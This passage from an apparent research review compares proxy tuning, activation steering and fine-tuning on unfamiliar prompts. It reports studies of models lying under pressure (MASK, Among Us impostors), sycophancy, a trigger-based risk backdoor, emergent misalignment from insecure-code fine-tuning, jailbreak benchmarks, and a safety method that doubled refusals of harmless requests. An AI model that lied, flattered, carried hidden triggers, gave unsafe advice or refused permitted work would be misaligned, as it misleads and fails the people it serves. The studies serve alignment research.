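Proxy tuning nearly matched LoRA on Llama 2 13B, which did badly without tuning. It made Qwen3 14B, the best of the untuned models, slightly worse. Qwen3's accuracy fell on five of the 11 datasets, and on judging whether sentences are grammatical it dropped from 84.9% to 69.3%. In every model family, a fully fine-tuned small model did better alone than the proxy-tuned large one. The Llama 2 results may make proxy tuning look better than it is, because the untuned model had so much room to improve.

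He and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training the small model to give good answers alone, then using it as one term in a sum. Their remedy, consistent proxy tuning, computes the training loss on the whole sum, s_M + s₊ − s₋, while updating only the small model behind s₊. If the large model already gets an example right, the loss is low and training changes the small model little. The method raised the ARC-Challenge score to 55.9%, and in Xie and colleagues' tests it closed most of the gap between ordinary proxy tuning and full fine-tuning. It needs the large model's scores on every training example, although Xie and colleagues got similar accuracy with about 1.5% as many queries by training a statistical model to predict the remaining scores.

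Both teams report accuracy for whole datasets, which doesn't show how often the small model reverses a correct answer. Some of the losses could instead come from the ratio between the large and small base models' probabilities. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this ratio can become extremely large for very unlikely tokens, which neither model may predict well. When they neutralized it for the least likely tokens, factual errors per prompt fell only from 0.300 to 0.289, and stricter cut-offs raised them to about 0.35.

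### Steering across model families

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes proxy tuning's need for a shared vocabulary by converting each model's token probabilities into next-byte probabilities. Every model then has the same small vocabulary, so the proxy-tuning formula applies as before.

They steered the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with OLMo 2 1B and its instruction-tuned version. Accuracy on GSM8K, the same arithmetic problems as GSM, rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, compared with 51.9% for the small tuned model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it rose from 27.8% to 59.5%, compared with 35.2% for the small tuned model. Since 27.8% is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, part of that gain probably comes from getting the base model to reason and answer in the required form. The experiment shows tuning can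 transfer between model families, but it did not include a directly tuned Llama 3.1 8B for comparison.

ALIGNBEAM, the probability-blending method from Chawla and colleagues, is meant for specialist models that lost their safety training when fine-tuned on medicine, finance or mathematics. The small model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and a judge model picked the safest of three candidate responses. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the medical model's refusals rose from 16.8% to 78.4%, the financial model's from 23.4% to 79.6%, and the mathematical model's from 12.6% to 63.5%.

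The mathematical model's accuracy on GSM8K fell by only 0.4 points, but Chawla and colleagues measured this with a single candidate, no judge and a more permissive prompt, so the full safety setting may reduce accuracy more. Under the full safety setting, the general-purpose base model Llama 3.1 8B refused 22.3% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, up from 11.0%.

Their results also allow a comparison with direct tuning, using that base model and its instruction-tuned version. The figures are the share of responses that each benchmark's own judge classified as safe.

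| Test | Base | Base with ALIGNBEAM | Directly tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 52.5% | 98.3% | 99.8% | 97% |
| HarmBench, standard | 49.1% | 91.6% | 95.2% | 92% |
| Sorry-Bench | 34.9% | 74.3% | 83.6% | 81% |
| HarmBench, contextual | 53.2% | 80.7% | 98.4% | 61% |
| WildJailbreak | 21.5% | 30.1% | 62.2% | 21% |

ALIGNBEAM nearly matches direct tuning on AdvBench's blunt requests but falls far behind on WildJailbreak, whose prompts spread a harmful request over several sentences of innocent-looking framing. The base scores are too high because the judges count incoherent text as safe, but that doesn't affect the comparison between the other two columns.

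The two treatments also differ in their safety data, because one gets its alignment from Qwen and the other from Llama's developers. When Chawla and colleagues used the directly tuned Llama model as the guide, ALIGNBEAM scored within 0.2 points of that model or better on the first four tests. They report no WildJailbreak score for that version. They attribute the weak WildJailbreak results to blending only the first few tokens.

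The gain from proxy tuning depends on the guide's size too. Chawla and colleagues also applied proxy tuning to Qwen2.5-7B, using guides of 7 billion and 0.5 billion parameters. Switching to the smaller guide reduced the gain in safe responses from 41.3 to 15.0 points on standard HarmBench and from 11.4 to 1.9 points on WildJailbreak.

ALIGNBEAM can even make a well-aligned model less safe. It lowered the directly tuned Llama model's WildJailbreak score from 62.2% to 52.0%, and lowered the score of a version with further LoRA training on wealth management from 81.4% to 62.9%. A small model that handles disguised requests poorly seems to have overridden a larger one that had handled them better.

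### How far these benchmarks count as distribution shift

Most of these experiments involve little or no shift between training and test data. Xie et al. and He et al. trained and tested on separate parts of the same datasets, as did Liu et al. for TriviaQA and GSM. Where proxy tuning does worse than direct fine-tuning in these tests, it does so on inputs similar to its training data.

The Llama 2 chat models are harder to classify because Meta did not publish all of their training data. AlpacaFarm's instructions are probably close to that data, and Meta explicitly trained the models to avoid toxic text. GSM is probably further from the training data, and proxy tuning did worst there, but arithmetic is also where a larger model helps most, so the test can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

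Direct tuning has a large lead over ALIGNBEAM on WildJailbreak, the clearest case of distribution shift. But ALIGNBEAM also trails on the plainer requests, and no setting in that comparison matches the two methods in strength.

The task-tuned Llama 2 models would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could stop training the 70B model directly on GSM early, when it matches the proxy-tuned model's score of 53.9%, and then test both models on arithmetic problems from a different source.

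## Matched experiments: activation steering against fine-tuning on new prompts and tasks

Activation steering relies on one fixed direction having the same effect on quite different prompts. Researchers have often tested this assumption for steering alone. They have less often compared steering with fine-tuning, and when they have, they mostly used prompts similar to those they tuned the methods on.

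### Adding instructions to the prompt

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, computed steering vectors for 40 datasets, most of them multiple-choice questions about a persona or a behaviour such as sycophancy. Each question has two options, one of which expresses the behaviour, and each dataset's vector is the average difference between the model's activations on the two options. They applied the vectors to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

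They measured the model's leaning towards the behaviour as

m = logit(option that shows the behaviour) − logit(other option)

at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the slope of this line steerability. If the model starts out evenly split between the options, a slope of 1 means that steering at a strength of 1 makes it choose the behaviour 73% of the time. A negative slope means that the vector works backwards.

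The shifted prompts included instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system message or before the user's question. Datasets that were steerable without the shift were mostly steerable with it. The rank correlation between steerability with and without the shift was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. On average, steerability was lower with the shift, particularly for Qwen.

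These correlations are encouraging, but they only show that the datasets kept roughly the same order. If every vector lost half its effect, the rank correlation would still be 1. The shift was also mild, because the model still had to answer the same kind of question by picking one of two options.

Tan and colleagues also found that a steering vector transferred less well between two kinds of prompt if the unsteered model behaved differently on them. The correlation was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen), but it is inconvenient because people mostly want to steer a model on prompts where it doesn't behave as it should.

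Results also varied a lot within each dataset, which the averages don't show. Even without any shift, several vectors moved almost half of the inputs in the wrong direction. How well steering worked depended mostly on the dataset, as the two models' steerability had a rank correlation of 0.769 on familiar prompts and 0.586 on shifted ones. A behaviour that steers badly in one model will probably steer badly in another, at least among chat models of that generation.

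### From multiple choice to free text

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) changed the inputs much more in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*. They computed vectors from the same collection of multiple-choice questions and applied them to Llama 3 8B and 70B. They generated 540 new questions of the kind users might ask, covering nine behaviours such as agreeableness and power-seeking. Half the questions offer a choice between two courses of action, and half are open-ended. One question is whether leaders in a crisis should centralize decisions or rely on their team.

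On held-out multiple-choice questions, steering increased the intended behaviour at strengths up to about 2 for the 8B model and 6 for the 70B model. Larger strengths garbled the text. On the new questions, Hao and colleagues saw no obvious effect at strengths between −10 and 10, apart from a faint upward slope between −2 and 2. They conclude that this kind of steering is reliable only on the distribution the vector came from.

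The result is bad for steering, but it may exaggerate the failure. The curves average over all nine behaviours, so a few vectors may have worked on the new questions too. Gains on familiar questions already varied between behaviours, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The scoring also changed between the two tests. Hao and colleagues counted the model's choices on multiple-choice questions, but on the new questions they had Llama 3 70B rate each response for behaviour and coherence, then multiplied the two ratings. A small change in preference between two options may not show up in a rating of a whole paragraph. The study also didn't include a model fine-tuned on the same multiple-choice questions, and training a model to pick option A might not have changed its essays on leadership either.

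Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested style instead of values. They computed vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone, rhetorical questions and rhyme, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They derived the vectors from answers to short questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. Using questions of the same kind, they chose the layer and strength that expressed each trait most strongly while keeping average coherence at or above 75 out of 100. They then had the steered models write summaries from 125 source texts and emails from 100.

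Many traits became much weaker in the new tasks, especially in summaries. Second-person writing and the use of headings transferred badly in both models. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that putting a particular style into a summary is unnatural for the models because summaries are impersonal. A few traits became stronger. Tweet style, for example, was among the hardest traits to produce on the short questions but increased sharply in the new tasks, perhaps because a summary is already short.

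It is hard to say how much of the loss comes from the vectors. GPT-4.1-mini scored the short answers from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2, so any difference between the judges could be mistaken for a failure to transfer. The steering strengths were also tuned only on the short questions. A direction could be right for emails but need a higher strength, and retuning on a few emails would show whether the direction or the strength was at fault. In either case, the loss still matters to someone who wants a vector that works without retuning.

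The experiments also tested combinations of steering vectors, which matters because alignment normally involves more than one trait. With two vectors on the short questions, each trait's score fell by 16 to 40 points on average, depending on the model and how the vectors were combined. With four vectors on the writing tasks, most methods produced no positive expression of the traits.

### Incoherent directions

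Averaging activation differences only makes sense if the differences point in roughly the same direction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama 2 7B chat and 36 datasets from the same collection. Steering moved about a third of the test examples in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. The vectors worked better on datasets where the individual differences had a higher cosine similarity to their average.

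A steering vector can have the right effect on average and still do harm on some prompts. Suppose the wanted behaviour lies at +1 along some axis for 70% of prompts and at −1 for the other 30%. The average is +0.4, so the vector moves that 30% in the wrong direction, and raising the strength moves them further.

More data does not solve this problem. Braun and colleagues found that vectors computed from different random samples of 200 to 500 examples were nearly identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. The average is therefore estimated precisely even on datasets where it describes individual examples poorly. Hao and colleagues found that performance levelled off at about 100 examples, though adding examples up to that point reduced side effects. At a strength of 2, a vector from one pair of examples cut the 70B model's MMLU score by 60%, compared with 8% for a vector from 89 pairs.

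Braun and colleagues also looked at how well the examples with and without the behaviour separate along the steering direction, using the discriminability index

d′ = (distance between the two means) / (typical spread around each mean)

Steering effects were larger and more reliable when d′ was higher. In a master's thesis that extends this work, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concludes that a constant vector is too simple to approximate behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly.

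*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) seems to contradict this. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and found no relationship between success and the separation of the positive and negative examples (a correlation of −0.05). But they measured the raw separation, whereas d′ divides it by the spread. Two groups whose means are 4 apart overlap heavily if the spread is 4, giving a d′ of only 1, while groups 2 apart with a spread of 0.5 have a d′ of 4. The findings are compatible if the spread differs a lot between behaviours. Bas and Novak scored free text, so it is also possible that d′ predicts success only on multiple-choice questions.

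Their results by type of behaviour fit the idea that a constant vector works best for changes that are similar across prompts. Steering scored 90.8 out of 100 for personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 from prompting the same model. For public figures it scored 51.4, against 89.1 for prompting. A model can be more agreeable in much the same way on every question, but to answer as Marie Curie it needs different facts about her for each one.

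### The strength a prompt needs

Even a good steering direction can fail at the wrong strength. Bas and Novak found that as they increased the strength, trait expression rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell steadily. The best strength also depended on the kind of behaviour. If it also varies between prompts, any fixed strength will be too weak for some prompts and damage the responses to others.

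*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) proposes choosing the steering strength for each prompt. Its method computes a concept vector from the prompt, compares it with the steering vector, and draws the strength from a probability distribution that depends on how similar the two vectors are. This could help when a steering vector is merely too weak on a new topic, but the added rule for judging similarity must also generalize.

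The best layer varies in the same way. *Where to Steer* (2026) found that steering at the best layer for each input, rather than at one fixed layer, raised steerability by 55% on average. The best layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 6.5 away in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. The 55% is an upper bound because it assumes the best layer is known, while a real system has to predict it and will sometimes be wrong.

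Some of steering's losses on new prompts may therefore come from fixed settings rather than bad steering directions. Fine-tuning has less of this problem in principle, because a weight update's effect on the activations depends on the prompt, but that effect may still be wrong for an unfamiliar prompt.

### Entangled features and the sycophancy test

A steering vector can also pick up a bias towards particular answers. Tan and colleagues balanced their training questions so that the desired answer was equally often A or B and, where relevant, equally often Yes or No. Many vectors still worked much better when the desired answer was one letter or word rather than the other, and on some datasets this bias accounted for a large part of the variation between inputs. There is little reason to expect a vector that depends on the answer format to keep working when the format changes.

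The damage can be less obvious when the unwanted part resembles the target. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tests whether a vector against sycophancy reduces only sycophantic agreement. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is given opposite views on each topic in separate conversations. For example, one user thinks that cats are better than dogs, and another thinks the reverse. A model that agrees with both users is being sycophantic. On factual topics, one of the two views is true, such as the view that the Earth is round, and a good intervention should leave agreement with the true statement unchanged.

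Buchan computed the vector at layer 8 by subtracting the average activation before agreeing from the average before disagreeing. The vector was added at a strength of 2. On the sycophantic topics, where the model had agreed 93% of the time, agreement fell by 89%. Agreement with true statements also fell, by 14% in the main analysis and 20% in a breakdown by category. For example, the model became less likely to affirm that the Earth is round and that vaccines do not cause autism. An evaluation that tested only false statements would not have shown this drop, because the model almost never agreed with those before steering.

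The side effect, reduced agreement with true statements, seems to grow under distribution shift. The vector's activations all came from prompts that told the model to talk like a friend having a casual conversation. When Buchan switched to a neutral prompt and steered at a strength of 1, agreement with true statements fell from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of 3% under the casual prompt. The neutral prompt alone had already reduced sycophantic agreement to 5%, so steering had almost nothing left to correct and did mostly harm.

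However, the real difference is probably smaller than 30% versus 3%. In a separate sweep over strengths with the casual prompt, agreement with true statements had already fallen from about 96% to 78% at a strength of 1, which would put the casual prompt's drop much closer to the neutral prompt's.

Buchan found that the model distinguishes between the two kinds of agreement internally: its activations before sycophantic and factual agreement varied along largely different sets of directions. But the steering vector overlapped about equally with both sets, so adding it could not single out sycophancy. The overlap therefore doesn't explain why sycophantic agreement fell so much further, which Buchan suspects is due to how the change carries through as the model writes.

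*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) suggests that a more local intervention may work better. In Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models, steering selected attention heads was more effective than steering other components. The paper also extends the test from TruthfulQA to questions from MMLU and ARC-Challenge. But it measures the share of correct answers that a model abandons after the user challenges them, and a model that had merely become more stubborn would also do well. One would still have to check that the model accepts valid corrections.

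Buchan's experiment tested one 8-billion-parameter model and did not include a fine-tuned model for comparison. Fine-tuning on examples of disagreement could easily have the same side effect. The problem also may not affect every behaviour. Buchan cites earlier work that found a single direction behind refusal in 13 models, which suggests that refusal is easier to isolate.

### AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with fine-tuning on the task of working a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into responses to unrelated instructions. For each of 500 concepts per setting, they generated 144 examples, half with the concept and half without. They used these to steer or fine-tune the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The fine-tuning methods used only the examples with the concept.

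A language model judge gave each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero overall, so a response that mentions the concept gets no credit if it scores zero for fluency.

| Method | What it changes | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
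|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| Full SFT | Weights | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Weights | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | Activations | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
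| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

Full SFT was run on only the smaller model and 20 concepts because of its cost. LoRA scored more than twice as high as the difference of averages, the kind of vector most of the transfer studies used. Wu and colleagues conclude that steering is still far behind prompting and fine-tuning.

However, the column showing what each method changes complicates this conclusion. Wu and colleagues class LoReFT as fine-tuning because, like SFT, it learns from the example responses. But it freezes the model's weights and trains a small, input-dependent edit to the activations, so it counts as a decoding-time method, like steering. It also scored higher than either method that changed the weights.

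Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 trains a single steering vector both to detect the concept and to produce it. On average it closed 81% of the gap between the difference of averages and LoRA. It slightly beat LoRA at layer 20 of the larger model but fell well behind at layer 31. RePS, a later way of training such vectors, narrows the gap further. Much of steering's deficit on AxBench therefore comes from computing the vector as a difference of averages. Training alone isn't enough, though. Wu and colleagues also trained a vector to predict the example responses, and it scored only 0.026.

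AxBench provides little evidence about distribution shift. Its test instructions came from AlpacaEval and were new to the models, but they were ordinary requests, much like the training ones. For concepts related to code or mathematics, the training instructions came from those fields, so the test involved some change of topic, but Wu and colleagues did not report results for those concepts separately.

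The comparison didn't match strengths either. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions and tested the best one on five others, but they tested each fine-tuned model without adjusting its strength. This gave the steering methods an advantage, since the tuning instructions came from the same source as the test instructions, yet the simple vectors still lost. Without fine-tuned models at several strengths, we can't compare whole curves, as Mukherjee and colleagues do for persona traits.

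The fine-tuned baseline was reasonable but not strong. Wu and colleagues tuned each method's settings separately, but they trained LoRA on only 72 positive examples per concept. On the larger model, LoRA scored little more than half as high as prompting. More or better data might well have raised its score.

### Well-chosen autoencoder features

The sparse autoencoders' low score may be partly due to bad labels. Training an autoencoder does not identify the concept each feature represents, so the features have to be labeled afterward. AxBench used labels written by a language model. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) replaced these with labels derived from Stack Exchange posts, which users had already tagged by topic.

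Their method selects features that are active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. It excludes tags that occur fewer than 50 times, drops features that seem to have little influence on the output, and keeps the 50 best matches. They applied it to 11 forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, and steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model by fixing the chosen feature at a constant value. On several forums, the average score was close to the LoRA score from AxBench. This held both at layer 32, the only layer they had used to develop the method, and at layer 17.

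Jørgensen and Hansen also steered 100 randomly chosen features with the original labels, and the scores were about as low as in AxBench. The improvement therefore probably came from choosing and labelling features better. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the strength for each feature, but Wu and colleagues describe doing the same for each concept.

The result is much weaker as a comparison with fine-tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench instead of training LoRA on their own concepts. Those concepts were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on the original ones. Their method also kept only concepts for which the autoencoder had a well-matched feature, whereas LoRA's score was averaged over concepts that had not been selected to suit it. If LoRA improved on the new concepts as prompting did, the gap would reopen.

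The test instructions again came from AlpacaEval, and Jørgensen and Hansen chose each feature's strength by cross-validation on 20 of them, so the test did not shift the prompts or match the strengths. The only real change of distribution was from the forum posts used to label the features to the generated responses used to test them. The features' success there shows that the labels carry over to text the model generates, but not that steering still works on unfamiliar requests. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" and think it more useful for research than for products.

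### Honesty under pressure

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) compared steering with fine-tuning on MASK, a benchmark of more than 1,500 examples that tests whether models lie. MASK first uses a neutral question to elicit the model's belief, then pressures the model to state something else. An answer counts as honest if it agrees with the model's belief, even if that belief is wrong.

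Their method steers at every layer instead of one, with a strength at layer ℓ of

α_ℓ = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²)

The steering strength follows a bell curve across layers, peaking at layer μ. With μ = 16 and σ = 4, for example, the strength is 1 at layer 16, 0.61 at layer 12 and 0.14 at layer 8. Each layer has its own vector, which comes from the main direction of difference between honest and dishonest examples at that layer.

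The schedule raised honesty from 20.8% to 38.0% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 27.0% to 33.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Steering at a single layer lowered Qwen's score to 24.4%, but on Mistral-7B it scored 40.7%, against 32.9% for the schedule. Góral and colleagues also compared schedules with the same total strength on the Llama and Qwen models. The bell curve scored higher than spreading the strength evenly, randomly or over a block of layers.

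The trained baseline was LoRRA, which trains a LoRA update towards the same difference between honest and dishonest activations that the steering vectors use. LoRRA made both the Llama and the Qwen model more honest than they were without steering, but the steering schedule improved them more. Single-layer steering made Qwen less honest, so it must have done worse than LoRRA on that model, and whether steering does better than fine-tuning on Qwen therefore depends on the version of steering.

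This comparison has three weaknesses as evidence about generalization.

- Góral and colleagues chose the steering layers and strengths on a quarter of MASK and reported average honesty over the whole benchmark. The test was therefore not shifted from the tuning data, and a quarter of it seems to have been the tuning data.
- They describe no comparable search for LoRRA's settings, and did not adjust the two methods to equal strength on any other set of prompts.
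- LoRRA trains a model to imitate a change in activations. That makes it a natural counterpart to steering but not a test of the usual way to train honesty, with SFT or DPO on honest answers. They also report no measure of fluency or general ability, so it is unclear what the extra honesty cost.

An experiment on a larger model gives better evidence that honesty vectors can transfer, but it doesn't show that they transfer better than training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) took an honesty vector from Llama-3.3-70B and applied it to a copy of the model that had become broadly misaligned after further fine-tuning on risky financial advice. That fine-tuning had lowered the model's honesty on MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%. Two versions of steering raised it to 79.4% and 74.6%, so the vector still worked after fine-tuning had changed the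 weights.

The same vector also worked in Among Us, a game in which impostors win by lying to their crewmates. Steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the crewmates' share of wins from 49% to 95% with one version and 80% with the other. The game is a much larger change of task than a new set of exam questions, so this result is evidence against the general claim that steering works only on familiar inputs. Honesty may be one of the behaviours with a coherent direction, or a 70-billion-parameter model may represent it more consistently than the small models in most of the other studies. These figures compare steered models with unsteered ones, so they don't show whether fine-tuning the misaligned copy on honest answers would have repaired it equally well.

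## Replacement experiments: can a fixed vector stand in for fine-tuning?

Most of the steering vectors that transferred badly came from multiple-choice questions or short contrasting answers. Replacement experiments instead start with fine-tuning that generalizes broadly. Researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow task and check that its behaviour also changes on quite different prompts. Then they return to the original weights and add a fixed vector to the activations in place of the weight change. If the broad behaviour still appears, where alignment is stored cannot by itself explain how it generalizes.

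Researchers can get the vector by averaging the changes that fine-tuning made to the activations, which tests whether fine-tuning acted like a constant shift. They can also freeze the model's weights and train a vector on the same data. If the trained vector works, that shows only that a vector can produce the behaviour, since the fine-tuned model may produce it in another way.

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, work out what averaging loses. If s is the strength of a LoRA update and x is the input to the layer, the activation is approximately

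h(x, s) ≈ h(x) + s · J(x)

where J(x) is the rate at which the activation changes as s rises from zero. J depends on the prompt, and a fixed vector replaces it with its average over a sample of prompts. Kunda and colleagues prove that the average squared error is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between any two sampled inputs and Q is the fastest that J can change from one input to another. So a vector is a good substitute when the update does nearly the same thing everywhere. The guarantee covers only the sampled prompts, and an unfamiliar prompt may lie well outside them.

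### Out-of-context reasoning

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, tested this on cases where fine-tuning generalizes surprisingly far. In out-of-context reasoning, a model draws on its fine-tuning data to answer questions of a different kind. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on four tasks:

- **Risky or safe behaviour.** The model learns to pick the risky option (or the safe one) in many scenarios, without labels. The test is whether it then describes itself as risk-taking or cautious.
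- **Functions.** It learns the outputs of a function with a random codename, such as 3x + 2, and must then describe the function in words and code.
- **Locations.** It learns the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, and must then name the city and answer questions about it.
- **Risk backdoor.** It learns to act riskily when a trigger appears in the prompt and safely otherwise, and must then report that it has a backdoor.

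LoRA on a single well-chosen layer did at least as well as LoRA on every layer. On Functions and Locations, the all-layer version barely generalized. Wang and colleagues looked at the vector that the single-layer update added at each of 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They left the backdoor task out of this analysis. On the other tasks, nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value. LoRA could have learned a different shift for each prompt, but the shifts it learned nearly all lay close to one line.

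Because the measure uses an absolute value, it counts two vectors that point in opposite directions as perfectly similar. It also ignores length. LoRA could therefore still have pushed harder on some tokens than on others, or in the opposite direction on some, which a fixed vector cannot do. Wang and colleagues extracted a fixed vector from the LoRA update and tested it on Functions. It produced out-of-context reasoning, but less reliably than LoRA.

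Vectors that the researchers trained directly did better, matching or beating LoRA on the three tasks other than the backdoor. On Functions and Locations, however, they added the vector only at the codename's tokens, so they had decided in advance where to intervene, which a LoRA update has to learn. Only the risky-or-safe task tests a vector without that help, and even there they added it only at the last token before the answer.

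On the backdoor task, both LoRA and the vectors scored below the original model when asked about the backdoor, so the task cannot distinguish the two methods. Both had still learned the backdoor itself almost perfectly, which is odd for a vector because Wang and colleagues added it whether or not the trigger was present. They suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that the token picks up a signal from the trigger if there is one. When they restored the original attention queries at that token in every layer, the backdoor stopped working. This is preliminary evidence that a fixed vector can produce conditional behaviour when the frozen model provides the signal for the condition.

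Retraining the vector from a different random start gave one pointing in a rather different direction. This means many different vectors work, so one vector's failure is weak evidence about whether another would succeed.

### Narrow training, broad misalignment

Replacement also works for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and turned the average change in its activations into a steering vector. With this vector added, the original model gave coherent harmful answers about as often as the fine-tuned model, or more often, in all 16 categories of harmful request. The main comparison used one fixed steering strength, so the higher rates may reflect stronger steering rather than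 broader generalization.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that such fine-tuning shifts activations in moderately to highly similar ways on training and test prompts. This helps explain why a constant vector works here, though part of the update may still depend on the prompt.

Mukherjee and colleagues give the most detailed account of how far such behaviour spreads. They trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba families, to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. They then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on other topics, such as cooking, cybersecurity and home repairs. They repeated the experiment with sycophancy, training on legal or medical questions. By varying the learning rate, training time and other settings, they produced models that showed each trait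 to many different degrees, and they fitted probit lines to the results.

In all 14 main pairings of training and test topics, a single line fitted to all five models explained at least about 90% of the variance. Lines fitted to four models also predicted the fifth with a typical error of about 10 percentage points, although a few predictions for unsafe advice were worse than guessing the average. Changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) moved the slope by at most 0.13 on the largest model. These settings mostly changed how strongly the model learned the trait, and the trait's spread to other topics changed accordingly.

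Changing which layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained did alter the slope. For models trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when only the last three. Late-layer training had the shallower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. To compare the two without a fitted line, they paired early- and late-layer models whose rates of unsafe advice on the training topic were within two percentage points of each other. Among pairs where that rate was at least 50%, the late-layer model's rate on new topics was lower by a median of 28 points.

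Two models can both have a trait in their weights and show it equally often on familiar prompts, yet differ greatly on unfamiliar ones, so "trained-in" is too coarse a category to predict generalization. The depth pattern did not hold for sycophancy, which spread almost completely to new topics whichever layers were trained. Limited spread is good when the trait is unsafe advice, but if a desirable trait behaved the same way, training only late layers would make it less likely to carry over.

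The pattern doesn't seem to depend on the scoring method. The main method classed 25% of a large sample of responses as unsafe and a stricter one classed only 4%, but late-layer training had the shallower slopes under both. The pattern also appeared in a model trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and scored against reference answers.

### Can the persona data match steering with fine-tuning?

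Mukherjee and colleagues also steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct towards unsafe advice. They took a copy fine-tuned on bad medical advice, subtracted its average activations on good medical answers from those on bad ones, and added the result to the original model, one layer at a time and at seven strengths. Steering worked best at middle layers and did little at early or late ones. The steering slopes were noisy and showed no consistent trend with depth, whereas the fine-tuning slopes for the same model and trait fell almost steadily.

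This is weak evidence against the idea that training a layer amounts to adding a vector there. At early and late layers, the steered model gave so little unsafe advice at any strength that its slopes there mean little.

Mukherjee and colleagues did not make a matched comparison between steering and fine-tuning, although one looks possible because their steering runs have familiar and unfamiliar scores at several strengths. Their matched pairs compare only early-layer with late-layer training, and their steering data cover one model and one trait.

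The sampling settings also differ. The steered model wrote its responses at a temperature of 1.0 with no cut-off for unlikely tokens, while the fine-tuned models wrote theirs at 0.7 with the least likely tokens excluded. More random sampling can change how often a model gives unsafe advice or produces nonsense, so a difference between the two sets of scores could come from the sampling alone. The published data therefore don't support a comparison at matched strength. Regenerating the fine-tuned models' responses at the steering settings would remove the sampling difference and would take little compute.

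### Taking the vector away again

A steered model can imitate a fine-tuned one without computing its answer the same way. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested what happens to a steering vector inside the network. Their vectors came from the outputs of a few attention heads and made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B perform word tasks, such as translating English into Spanish, when the examples in the prompt were scrambled.

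They added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, which left in place any changes the layers in between had made in response. If those layers had already converted the vector into a representation of the task, the effect should have survived. In all 14 cases, the effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, at about layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama.

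Steering apparently works because the vector stays in the activation, to which each layer only adds, and later layers keep responding to it. It does not seem to switch the model into a new state that maintains itself. The effect on an unfamiliar prompt therefore depends on how many later layers respond to the vector in that context. Shih and colleagues did not subtract a fine-tuned model's shift in the same way, so their result is not evidence that weight changes are more self-sustaining. The test also covered only layers within a single pass through the network, so it does not show what would happen later in a conversation after someone turned the steering off.

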